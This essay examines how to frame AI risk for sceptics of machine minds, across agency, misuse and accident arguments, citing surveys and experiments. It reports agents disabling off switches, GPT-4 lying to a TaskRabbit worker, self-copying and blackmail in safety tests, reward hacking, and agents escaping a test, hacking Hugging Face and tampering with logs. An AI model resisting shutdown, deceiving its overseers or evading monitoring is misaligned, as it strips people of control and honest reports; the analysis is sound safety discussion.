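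MIRI points out that Nick Bostrom defined his subject in *Superintelligence* without taking a position on consciousness. In a footnote, he added that he made no assumption about whether such a machine could have "true intentionality", meaning thoughts that are really about something. Searle's review of the book mentions neither passage. In an earlier paper, Bostrom had warned against attributing human abilities to simple devices, giving the example of a person who says that a vending machine is taking a long time to "think" about their hot chocolate.

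According to MIRI, the mental vocabulary is only shorthand, and a reader who dislikes it can rephrase the argument without it. MIRI gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you were trapped on a giant chessboard while Deep Blue steered a robotic knight that could crush you, you would care much more about which outcomes the computer tends to bring about, and how good it is at that, than about whether it meets a philosopher's definition of a chess player.

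Stuart Russell has put the argument in at least two ways, which may suit different audiences. The famous version is about a robot sent to fetch coffee. In an account of his dispute with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, reposted by the French site Parlons Futur, Russell says that the robot "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead." He argues that any goal therefore gives the robot a reason to preserve itself, and that it would kill a person who threatened it on the way. But "dead" is a word for living things, so a listener who thinks of AI as a kind of toaster may object to the word and not consider the argument.

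Russell's other version, in his reply to Brooks, does not involve a robot. If a system optimises a score that depends on only some of the things it can affect, it will often push the others to extreme values, because the score does not constrain them. In the parcel example, the score depends on deliveries and not on the switch, so the switch is one of those other things. This version may use the least mental language, but it is also the hardest to picture.

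The physicist Max Tegmark remarks in *Life 3.0* (2017) that a person chased by a heat-seeking missile would take no comfort from the thought that machines can't have goals. The comparison is a good reply to the idea that only things with feelings are dangerous. It gives little support to the claim about shutdown, because a missile doesn't devise new ways of reaching its target, and somebody fired it. Someone who denies that machines have goals can agree that the missile is dangerous and call it a case of misuse.

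The latest rewording comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They keep the word "want" but change its meaning. In a passage quoted in Kraus's (2025) review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, they say they will describe the chess program Stockfish as "wanting" to win when it defends its pieces, lays traps and ends up winning. *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the book's online supplement, explains that an AI "wants" something in this sense if it reliably steers the world toward certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting as circumstances change, and that it may do so without human-style desires or feelings.

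*The Road to Wanting*, also from the supplement, uses examples to show that wanting in this sense comes in degrees. A rock rolling downhill doesn't want anything, but an object that kept changing course to avoid ravines on its way down would begin to. A thermostat that holds a house between 70 and 74°F wants in the most minimal way, and if its thermometer sticks at 67 it will run the heater indefinitely. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre found a digger wasp that reinspected her burrow each of the roughly forty times he moved her cricket a few inches, while a wasp in another colony changed her routine after two or three rounds. A beaver whose twigs snap can look for a different sort of twig. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that things higher on this scale can overcome more kinds of obstacle, and that training an AI to succeed at hard tasks moves it up the same scale.

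The philosophical basis for this is Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting what a thing will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Dennett contrasted it with the physical stance, in which you predict from the laws of physics, and the design stance, in which you predict from what the thing is built to do, as when you expect an alarm clock to ring at seven. Nobody can predict the chess program Stockfish's next move from voltages, and reading its code would take too long, but assuming that it wants to save its queen often gives the right answer.

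Dennett went further and held that having beliefs is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't depend on that claim. A person can use the stance to predict what a machine will do and still think that nothing inside it wants anything. The two writers' own view of machine feelings is close to this. In *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, another page of the supplement, their best guess is that today's AI is probably not conscious and that superintelligence wouldn't have to be. They compare it to a robotic arm, which works well without blood.

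### Objections to the word "want"

Searle held that Deep Blue did not literally play chess, because a player has to be conscious of playing. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard quotes another passage from the same review, in which Searle says that inner processes are what matter in building an artificial brain. If those are wrong, "the behavior that results is irrelevant." In its strongest form, the view is that any purpose a machine appears to have comes from the people who built it, so it has no purpose of its own that could lead it to pursue a goal nobody gave it.

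In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, Hibbard (2014) disagrees with Searle, arguing that the danger of AI lies in what it does. Google put great effort into making its self-driving cars safe, and nobody thought the cars had to be conscious to hit someone.

Häggström has a neater reply, based on Searle's own admission that a computer program might in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. Since a human can want to wipe out humanity, the duplicate could form the matching z-desire, like the chess program with its rooks, and would act just as the human would. Searle has to accept this or take back the admission. The reply refutes his claim that machines without motives can't set out to destroy us, but it doesn't show that anyone will build a machine that behaves this way.

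The computer scientist Lance Fortnow had read the argument worded in terms of behaviour and still rejected it. In *Computers Don't Want* (2025), on the blog Computational Complexity, he reviews Yudkowsky and Soares's book and describes a computer as a device that follows simple instructions. He grants that simple instructions can produce behaviour nobody understands, citing Rice's theorem, which rules out any general method for determining facts about a program's output from its code. But he says that our failure to understand a program is no evidence that it has desires, and that goal-directed behaviour in AI is "a property of its training". He also notes that the book introduces wanting as a manner of speaking but then repeatedly describes AI as though it had preferences and acted in its own interest.

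Readers replied in the comments that human brains may also do nothing but compute, and that a thing can follow instructions at one level and be an agent at another. One could avoid that potentially long dispute by accepting Fortnow's description. If training can produce goal-directed behaviour, it might also produce behaviour that keeps an off switch from working, and an engineer trying to use the switch would have the same problem whatever the behaviour is attributed to.

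Fortnow denies that AI has wants, so his response is direct evidence, though from only one person. He read a book-length argument that AI will pursue goals of its own, worded for readers like him, and came away more worried about how people would use AI, "whether through malicious misuse or misplaced trust." He said that a crafty, sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could no doubt do it, but he doubted that there would be such an AI.

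### Objections to the predicted behaviour

Other critics disagree about how machines will behave, so removing the mental words from the argument would not persuade them. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *We're told to fear robots*, in Popular Science (2018), that intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal, while the goal comes from somewhere else. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he writes. He argues that human reasoning is accompanied by rivalry and greed because natural selection is a competition, and that a designed intelligence could just as easily resemble the shmoos, cartoon creatures that cheerfully barbecue themselves for people to eat.

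LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, in Scientific American (2019). They argued that animals have a survival instinct because they evolved, which AI did not, and that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate any more than horns do. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight for dominance, though nobody supposes the males are more intelligent. LeCun and Zador still expected AI to become a weapon and to put people out of work, and wrote that even in the worst case "we will have only ourselves to blame."

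MIRI agrees that a very intelligent system could have almost any final goal, so intelligence alone won't make it seek conquest. But very different final goals can call for the same means. Bostrom gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It would still benefit from unlimited computing power and from removing anyone likely to interrupt it. Russell's robot, which is told only to fetch coffee, likewise needs no survival instinct to have a reason to stay switched on. The argument from evolution is a good reason to doubt that machines will value survival for its own sake, but it doesn't show that they won't seek survival as a means to other goals.

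The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks even this argument gets intelligence wrong. In *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, a 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, she observes that a person sent for coffee doesn't start gathering the world's resources or making sure that nobody can stop them. She says it is a mistake to assume that intelligence works by single-minded maximising. People do care about other things, and they settle for a decent cup. Whether a trained machine would also stop at "good enough" depends on the machine, and the calculations in the parcel example can't show whether it would.

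The chess program is the most contested example here, because both sides use it. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, writing for Human Progress, notes that no chess engine resists being switched off just before it delivers checkmate, even though "you can't checkmate if you're unplugged." Its goal covers only one game, or even one move. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project, goes further and calls such resistance impossible by definition, because people define the program's goal over possible chess moves, and pulling a plug out of reach is not a chess move.

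The chess program Stockfish is often used to explain how a machine can "want" something, because it pursues a win relentlessly without having feelings. People who deny that machines have minds can reply that a program that is relentless within a game need not be relentless outside it. They can say the same about Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which predicts a system's behavior by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Assuming that Stockfish "wants to win" predicts its next move very well, but doesn't correctly predict what happens when someone tries to unplug it.

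The usual reply is that AI systems can take a growing range of actions. A chess engine can only move pieces, but an office assistant with access to email, servers and the administrator's password can affect its own off switch or the person in charge of it. It therefore meets the first assumption of the parcel example, which Stockfish never could. Kraus notes that businesses are already trying to build more autonomous AI agents because they might be profitable. Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, argues that competence at long projects and wantlike behaviour occur together, because finishing a long project means overcoming obstacles. He calls the point almost tautological, which is also its weakness, because a tautology can't establish whether a real system will treat its off switch as an obstacle.

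Boudry's second objection is about design. In *What Does AI Want?*, he complains that the word "goal" covers two different things: an evolved creature's drives, which are non-negotiable and stay the same in every context, and a program's goals, which can have limits. In the Human Progress essay, he proposes instructing AI systems to pursue a target only while they are running and subject to further instructions, and perhaps adding that any resistance to shutdown sets the reward to zero. Both proposals can be added directly to the parcel example.

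| What the program's score counts | Switch working | Switch disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Finished jobs | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Finished jobs, leaving out nights when an engineer shuts it down | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Finished jobs, but zero for disabling the switch | 0.72 | 0 |
| The same, if engineers notice only one disabled switch in ten | 0.72 | 0.81 |

Under the first of Boudry's rules, the program gains nothing by disabling or protecting the switch, so it might still disable it by accident. The zero-reward rule works perfectly if the penalty always applies. But if engineers have to notice the tampering first, the program gains by disabling the switch whenever the chance of getting caught is lower than the chance of shutdown, which is 20 percent here. A firm that often shuts its programs down would therefore need to watch them more closely.

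Boudry is right that AI systems will not inevitably resist shutdown, but it is less clear whether anyone can reliably give a modern system a rule against it. Kraus describes how engineers build a large language model by adjusting billions of numbers until the outputs improve, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the model will do. Developers therefore have to train the model not to resist shutdown and hope that the training has worked. Yudkowsky and Soares think it won't. They compare training to evolution, which selected humans for survival and reproduction but produced creatures that crave ice cream. Kraus finds the comparison weak, because no engineer was there to pause evolution, run tests and make changes.

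This disagreement is about engineering and doesn't depend on whether machines want anything. Boudry denies that AI systems have the kind of goals animals have, and he thinks fears of AI domination are mistaken. But he writes that it would "obviously be foolish" to design an AI that resists its maker. He and Russell could both call for tests of whether a system accepts shutdown.

Pinker also objects to stories about machines that take instructions too literally. He says they assume an AI brilliant enough to rewire human brains but stupid enough to misunderstand a simple request, and engineers who would put it in charge of everything without testing it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the point about understanding. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, from their supplement, they write that a skilled AI would know exactly what its operators meant, but they worry that it won't care. "Care"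 is another mental word, which is a problem for readers who deny that machines have minds. Without it, the reply would be that a program can accurately represent what people meant and still rank its actions by something else. Pinker's essay is dated on testing. In 2018 he knew of no projects to build a general artificial intelligence, whereas Kraus describes company executives who openly plan to build a superintelligence.

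### Tests in which people supplied the goal

People who argue that AI will pursue goals of its own now cite experiments in which chatbots lied or tried to avoid replacement. The Quanta essay examines the transcripts of two of them. In one, researchers told the model GPT-4 to hire a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to get past a puzzle that keeps robots off websites. They gave it a TaskRabbit account, a credit card and the name Mary Brown, and prompted it when it lost track. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 said that it had a vision impairment, an excuse the researchers had not supplied. The historian Yuval Noah Harari nonetheless tells this as a story about a machine that worked out how to manipulate people.

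The other story comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI. He told a London audience in July 2025 that a chatbot had copied itself to another server when it learned that it would be replaced, and that it "really doesn't want to be shut down." The essay traces this to a test by the safety group Apollo Research, although Hinton said he had relied on a paragraph in a document from the AI company Anthropic. In Apollo's transcripts, a person told the chatbot to advance renewable energy and said that nothing else mattered. Apollo had also planted a company email saying that the chatbot would be shut down because the firm had dropped that goal, and explaining how the chatbot might copy itself.

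This is a serious problem for anyone who says that chatbots have developed a will to live. It is less of a problem for the off-switch argument, in which people always supply the goal. Hinton told the essay's author that a sufficiently intelligent agent will work out that it has to survive in order to do what people have asked. The experiment doesn't test this argument well, because an email explaining the escape route leaves the chatbot very little to work out. A better test would give a system an ordinary task, without dramatic emphasis or hints, and compare its behaviour when shutdown would and would not interfere with the task.

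The essay concludes that there is no reason to fear that AI will develop a will to live and trick people to avoid shutdown, unless people tell it to. That exception is large, because people constantly tell AI systems to achieve things. The essay's other main source, the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, argues that self-preservation can't be a mere subgoal. In his view, a system cares about surviving only if its own activity keeps it in existence, as a cell's does, and nothing a chatbot says affects whether it continues to exist. He may well be right about caring, but his argument is a biological version of Searle's objection, and Häggström's reply applies to it too.

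*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares studies of AI "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers relied too much on anecdotes, read human traits into the animals, and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. The paper argues that the scheming studies have the same faults, including a loose use of mental words. It does not claim that AI systems can't scheme. Part of this objection is about wording, since researchers who report that a model "wanted" to avoid replacement are assuming what the experiment was supposed to test. Plainer language would help with that, but a study without a control condition would still need one.

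Critics of these tests still see a danger in the behavior they elicit. Boudry discusses an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude, playing an email agent at a fictional company, threatened to expose an executive's affair unless he called off its replacement. He regards this as a language model continuing a story full of obvious cues, but he also says that role-play "functionally equivalent to deception" is reason enough to deny today's agents unrestricted use of people's email and bank accounts. Mitchell similarly warns in Quanta that systems with access to a bank account could do catastrophic harm "even if they're just role-playing". Neither believes that today's systems have a drive to survive. A speaker whose audience agrees with them could start with a machine that acts out a villain because its training data is full of villains, though that message is closer to the accident framing.

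### Whether the argument persuades, and whether wording matters

The earliest systematic evidence on how experts respond to the agency argument is from March 2022, before ChatGPT, when Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts, presented standard arguments for existential risk from AI and asked what they thought. The nine statements in Field's survey are based on these interviews. They include the "tools" claim and the claim that we can always turn AIs off, so experts in 2022 were already disputing both that AI would be an agent and that it would behave as predicted, although Field does not report how many people raised each objection.

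According to Field, Gates also found that machine-learning researchers preferred technical material by other machine-learning researchers to philosophical material. Russell's point about unconstrained variables might therefore be better received by that audience than the example of the coffee-fetching robot. But in Field's own experiment, none of the readings measurably changed experts' minds.

In Field's survey, 35 percent of the experts agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI. On a five-point scale, where 1 is the strongest disagreement, academics averaged 2.93 and safety researchers 1.29. The same safety researchers were much closer to neutral on whether AIs will be tools without goals. They seem much surer that an off switch could fail than that AI will have goals of its own. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, so this is weak evidence that a speaker could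 argue about the off switch without addressing whether AI will have goals.

Experts who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than people, were also less likely to agree that we can always turn AI off. Fifteen percent of them agreed, compared with 41 percent of the other experts. As with instrumental convergence, those who knew about it may have had doubts before they read about it.

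An experiment that described the same risk in two ways would settle the question of wording. Half the participants, chosen at random, would read that an AI disables its off switch because it wants to survive. The other half would read that it does so because its expected score is higher with the switch disabled. None of the experiments by Field, by Pauketat and colleagues or by Hou and colleagues did this. Hou and colleagues came closest by comparing human-like and plain wording, but the part of their study that used articles about catastrophic risk did not compare wordings.

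These studies found little or no difference on nearly every outcome, which is some reason to expect a small effect on average. But the average is weak evidence about people who deny machine minds, who are the most likely to stop listening at the word "wants". Removing the word might not be enough to keep them listening. The Corion experiments suggest that a careful speaker who talks only about scores and switches may still have to say outright that the machine feels nothing.

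## Arguments that people will misuse AI

Someone who warns about misuse doesn't have to explain what a machine wants. In the blackout story, an extortion gang wants money, and the software opens the breakers because someone with a valid password told it to. The story doesn't depend on the software having an inner life, so even someone who denies that machines could ever have goals can accept it.

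One respondent told Rethink Priorities that AI "will only do as programed". This is an objection to the agency framing, but it supports the misuse framing, because a machine that does whatever it is told will also follow instructions from a gang.

The listener has to believe that AI makes people more capable of harm, and some people who deny machine minds doubt that too. They may reason that if a chatbot is only a jumble of statistics, a terrorist might learn more from a library. Others think that demanding work requires feelings, as much of the public did in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, so they may doubt that AI could do a virologist's job. A speaker may have to show them what AI can do.

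### Terrorists, governments and small groups

The argument about terrorists is that few people want to kill thousands of strangers, few people know how to make a weapon that could do it, and hardly anyone belongs to both groups. AI could change this by giving the first group the knowledge of the second. In an invented example, if 2,000 people wanted to kill on this scale and one in 1,000 of them knew how to make the weapon, there would be two potential attackers. If AI raised the share who knew how to one in 50, there would be 40, even though no one's intentions had changed. The real increase would probably be smaller, because an attacker also needs materials, a workplace and time to work unnoticed, and people trying to stop attacks can use AI too.

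Some arguments about misuse involve weapons and infrastructure that already exist. In an August 2025 questionnaire, the Program for Public Consultation (2025) told respondents about concerns that "bad actors" could use AI to take down energy grids or take control of military weapons systems.

Another version of the argument concerns government surveillance. A secret police force can record every phone call in a country, but somebody has to listen to the recordings, and a shortage of listeners has always protected most people from most surveillance. Software that transcribes calls and flags suspicious ones removes much of that protection. This version depends little on future advances in technology, and the software in it does only clerical work.

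The third version of the argument is that AI could help small groups seize power. Someone who wants to take over a country normally needs thousands of soldiers and officials to go along, and some of them may refuse or warn others. If AI systems could do their work, a general or a company's executives might need only a few accomplices. The danger is that AI would follow orders that people might refuse, so a listener who is sure that AI has no conscience should find this scenario more worrying. It is also the most speculative of the three, because it requires AI that can replace many people.

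Besides criminals and foreign governments, Americans worry about their own military's use of AI. TechSpot reports that in Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 51 percent opposed letting the military use AI to select targets and 36 percent supported it. Almost 70 percent of Generation Z were opposed, while 47 percent of the Silent Generation, the oldest group, were in favour. YouGov (2026) reports that an Economist/YouGov poll from the same month found more support than opposition for limits on the military's use of AI tools. Some of these people may be worried about accidents, such as the software picking the wrong building, rather than misuse.

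### Which danger people rank higher

In its September 2026 survey, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans which concerned them more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two percent chose humans, 33 percent chose AI agents, 12 percent gave no opinion, and 2 percent volunteered that neither would harm humanity. Among those who chose one of the two options, about 61 percent chose humans.

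CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published 12 days earlier, also found that more Americans worried about people using AI for harm than about AI models acting on their own to harm people. A majority of the sample had each worry, so some people must have had both. Quinnipiac's question couldn't show this overlap because it made respondents choose.

Other answers in the Quinnipiac poll also suggest that people who worry more about human misuse than about AI agents don't necessarily dismiss the danger from AI itself. Because 73 percent of adults were concerned about AI threatening human survival, at least 25 percent must have had that concern and also been more worried about misuse. That is nearly half of everyone who was more worried about misuse, and the true share could be much higher. But the survival question didn't specify how AI would threaten humanity, so some of them may have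 been thinking of misuse there too.

Democrats are more worried than Republicans about AI in general. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called its risks very serious. We can't infer from these figures how each party would answer Quinnipiac's question, because people can be more afraid of hackers than of rogue software however worried they are about AI overall.

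### What worries AI researchers most

AI researchers also name human use of AI as a worry more often than AI acting on its own. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked people who had recently written papers on AI, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In June and July 2024, 3,718 people answered. The team sorted each answer into up to three of 51 categories.

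Malicious use came first, at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, at 9.9 percent. The team defined misuse as incorrect or inappropriate use. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Existential risk, the fear that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, accounted for 3.4 percent.

The seven-to-one ratio depends on which categories go on each side. Alignment and control made up another 4.0 percent, advanced AI 2.0 percent and disempowerment 1.0 percent. Together with existential risk, these come to at most 10.4 percent, about the same as malicious use alone. Some of the answers about overuse and blind trust describe honest mistakes and would fit the accident framing better. Adding misinformation (8.8 percent) and fraud (0.9 percent) to the human-use side would widen the gap again. Human use of AI comes out ahead on most ways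 of counting, but usually by less than seven to one.

In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, the survey's main coder, reports that few of the respondents who worried about misuse described a particular case. One wrote that AI is a powerful tool that people can misuse "in the wrong hands". The team classified this answer as misuse, although "wrong hands" suggests malice.

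Respondents were also asked for only one worry, so a researcher who put criminals first could still consider rogue AI a serious danger. More than three quarters of the experts in Field's survey thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Both surveys probably attracted people interested in the subject. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors, and only 7.6 percent started the survey. The answers are also more than two years old.

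Several of the answers come from people who deny that AI thinks, so they are direct evidence, but only about those individuals. One researcher was unconcerned and wrote, "Nothing, it's just a software." Two others made similar denials but were worried. One's greatest worry was that AI "does not think and has no ethics or morals." The other worried that people fail to recognise that current AI is not intelligent and is only a fancy name for statistical methods.

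The clearest statement of the misuse position came from someone who worried about how bad actors, armed forces and "profit-hungry corporations" use AI for their own benefit. The AI they had in mind was much stupider than the "super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself", which did not worry them. They dismissed rogue AI without saying why, so they may have thought that machines cannot have goals, or only that machines with goals are a long way off.

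### Why people might prefer this framing

People could rank misuse above rogue AI because they deny that machines have minds, because they are more familiar with misuse, or because they think misuse is more likely. Quinnipiac's figures do not show which of these reasons people had.

Only a poll that asks the same people both questions could show whether the 52 percent who chose humans are connected to the 47 percent in Verasight's survey who said that their AI assistant has no intentions. If 75 percent of the deniers and 32 percent of everyone else chose humans, the total would be 52 percent, and denial would make a large difference. The total would also be 52 percent if both groups chose humans at that rate, in which case denial would make no difference.

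Familiarity is at least as plausible an explanation. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their survey of researchers with a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics. Asked to pick AI's negative effects from a list, both groups most often chose disinformation, use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. All three are things people do, and all were in the news long before anyone reported on rogue AI agents. Someone whose mother has lost money to a voice-cloning scam can worry about criminals without having any view on machine minds. If familiarity explains the answers, the share who choose AI agents should rise as agents cause more incidents, and Quinnipiac could test this by repeating its question.

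Some people may accept that a machine could pursue goals of its own but expect it to happen in fifty years, if at all. The researcher survey gives this explanation some support. Among researchers who considered artificial general intelligence (AGI) inevitable, 5 percent named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 percent of those who didn't think it inevitable. (AGI usually means AI that can match people at most mental tasks, though the survey didn't define it.) The second group was more likely to name hype (10 percent, compared with 2 percent of the first). But the great majority of those who considered AGI inevitable still named something other than existential risk or alignment, so doubt about AGI can't be the main reason so few researchers put existential risk first.

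The wording of Quinnipiac's question may have mattered too. "AI being used by humans to do harm" covers harms from phone scams to war, while "autonomous AI agents" is narrower and more technical. Some people may have chosen humans because they weren't sure what an agent was.

A speaker would need a different approach for each reason. Someone who denies that machines can have goals might be receptive to an argument about what software does, whether or not that behavior is called a goal. Someone who has never heard of AI acting against instructions might be receptive to a well-documented case. For someone whose doubt is about timing, test results from current systems would be more relevant than philosophy.

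### Which policies the framing favours

The policies that people favour depend on whom they expect to misuse AI. People who fear criminals may favour prosecuting offenders, checking customers' identities and blocking dangerous requests. Those who fear terrorists may favour keeping the most capable systems in a few trusted hands. Someone who fears a power grab may see that as giving the systems to the people most likely to misuse them, and may prefer to spread the technology widely. Malicious use was the most common worry among the researchers in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, yet most of them wanted advanced AI models to be open source, which usually means that anyone can download and run them. For people who fear a foreign government, the natural response is to build better AI first.

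Andreessen, who denies that machines have wants, combines several of these views. He grants that AI will help bad people do bad things, but says existing laws already cover most of those things. He thinks the greatest risk is that China will dominate AI. President Trump has made a similar case. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that he has resisted slowing AI down because he is concerned that China will gain an advantage.

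Someone persuaded only that people will misuse AI could support every policy in the first four rows of this table, but those policies would do little to reduce the danger from a system that escapes its developers' control. The right-hand column uses the parcel-routing program from the off-switch example.

| Policy | Gang with a stolen password | Program that disables its off switch |
|---|---|---|
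| Prosecute people who use AI for crime | Deters some gangs | There may be no crime to prosecute |
| Check who the customers are | Makes a stolen account harder to use | The customer is an honest delivery firm |
| Block dangerous requests | Could stop the order to open the breakers | The firm asked only for parcel routes |
| Build better AI than rival countries | Little effect, unless better AI also improves defences | May leave less time for testing |
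| Secure the system | Keeps intruders out | Helps if the system also can't get out |
| Test the system before release | Helps if testers try to misuse it | Helps if testers check whether it accepts shutdown |

Policing how people use AI can also divert attention from developers. Karanam points out that the researchers' focus on what happens after AI leaves the laboratory matches recent calls from "techno-optimists" to regulate how people use AI rather than how companies develop it. But two thirds of the researchers agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world effects.

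The public also doesn't seem to conclude from the danger of misuse that the country should race ahead. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Together these groups make up 77 percent of adults, so they must include more than half of the people who were more worried about human misuse than about AI agents. In a Fox News survey of registered voters in December 2025, which posed the trade-off more directly, 8 in 10 preferred careful development, while 2 in 10 preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025). Most voters in every group preferred caution, but men, Republicans, conservatives and people aged 65 and over were more likely to favour speed.

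The AP-NORC poll of September 2026 found similar priorities. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes the two parties as similar on human control but further apart on competition with other countries. An appeal to stay ahead of China may therefore attract one party more than the other. People with quite different fears can support "human control", since it could mean keeping AI out of criminals' hands or being able to switch it off.

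Someone who wants to prevent both kinds of harm can reply that the framing matters less than it seems, because the last two policies in the table help prevent both. Securing a computer system makes it harder for thieves to break in and can also make it harder for a program to get out. If testers find that a model can break into a power company's network, that finding is useful whether a person or the model itself might direct the attack. Eighty-six percent of Americans in Quinnipiac's poll supported independent safety standards for AI companies, so a speaker may be able to win support for testing without discussing machine goals.

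This reply is good but incomplete, because security and testing have to look for different things in the two cases. Security against theft is designed to detect outsiders trying to get in, and may do little to monitor a program that already has permission to use the network. In a misuse test, testers ask the system for something harmful, such as instructions for an attack, and check whether it refuses. A system could refuse every such request and still disable its off switch while routing parcels on an ordinary night. To check for this, testers have to give it harmless work and see what it does when an engineer tries to shut it down. A legislature worried only about criminals might not think to require that test.

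## Arguments about accidents, and what a real incident changed

Someone who doubts that machines have goals and that chatbots are much use to terrorists can still believe that software breaks, and arguments about accidents depend on little more than that. Some people's reasons for not worrying about AI can even support these arguments. The person who complained to Rethink Priorities about Siri's dictation took its failings as evidence that AI is too feeble to be dangerous, but they are also a reason to keep AI away from a power grid.

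Most Americans expect AI to cause unintended harm. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5 percent said that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7 percent said that it will have valuable unintended outcomes. These figures are for the general public, not specifically for people who deny that machines have minds.

### Small faults that add up

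The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the classic account of such harm in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. Other readings made it seem that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. Part of the reactor core melted, although none of these faults alone would have done much damage.

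Perrow argued that accidents like this are close to inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see. Tight coupling means that each step follows the last too quickly for anyone to intervene. A nuclear plant has both properties. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly easy to understand, while a university is complicated but loosely coupled, so staff have time to fix a mix-up over exam rooms.

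In the accident version of the blackout story, one utility's program sets off another's on the power grid before anyone can intervene. Both programs work as their designers intended, and the accident doesn't require either of them to want anything.

Some researchers think Perrow was too pessimistic. The political scientist Todd La Porte and his colleagues studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and fast but have few disasters. They attributed this to constant training, backups and a habit of reporting mistakes. Perrow thought backups could cause new accidents by making a system harder to understand. A person who denies that machines have minds can take either side, because the dispute is about engineering and management.

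### A high score and an unfinished race

Accidents can also happen when a machine learning system does exactly what it is rewarded for. In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program that had learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI trained the program to get the highest score it could, assuming this would teach it to race. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles hitting them. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way. It never finished the race, but its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players.

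The training made moves more likely if high scores had followed them, and circling the lagoon produced high scores, so the program could learn to circle without wanting points.

The boat program contained nothing that represented the engineers, who could fix the problem by changing how they scored it. Suppose instead that a program can predict what engineers will do. It runs ten races, and earns 100 points for finishing one or 120 for circling. If it circles openly, the engineers notice after the first race and change the scoring, so it has to finish the other nine to earn anything. If it can show them a false recording of a normal race, it can circle every time:

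Circling openly: 120 + 9 × 100 = 1,020

Circling and hiding it: 10 × 120 = 1,200

If deceiving the engineers earns a higher score, a program that picks the highest-scoring action will deceive them. The engineers made the same mistake about the score as in the first case, but this program also works against the people trying to correct it. This moves the argument from the accident framing to the agency framing. The boundary between the two is blurred because systems can plan to different degrees, but it affects what a speaker can claim. Most accidents end once somebody notices and repairs the fault, which makes them easy to believe in but makes it hard to explain how one could cause human extinction. A few, such as a false alarm in an automated missile system, could do their damage before anyone reacts. Otherwise, a speaker who wants to argue that AI could cause extinction has to describe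 a system that keeps going when people try to stop it.

### One incident, told three ways

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. The agents got out of the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. According to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), neither company knew about it at first.

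Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised "message board". About 1,200 agents were involved, each in what was supposed to be its own sealed-off environment. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, writes that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole exercise. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

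As with the boat, the engineers used a score as a proxy for what they wanted. But changing a log makes sense only as a way to affect what someone will later read in it, so this case is much closer to the program that hides its circling.

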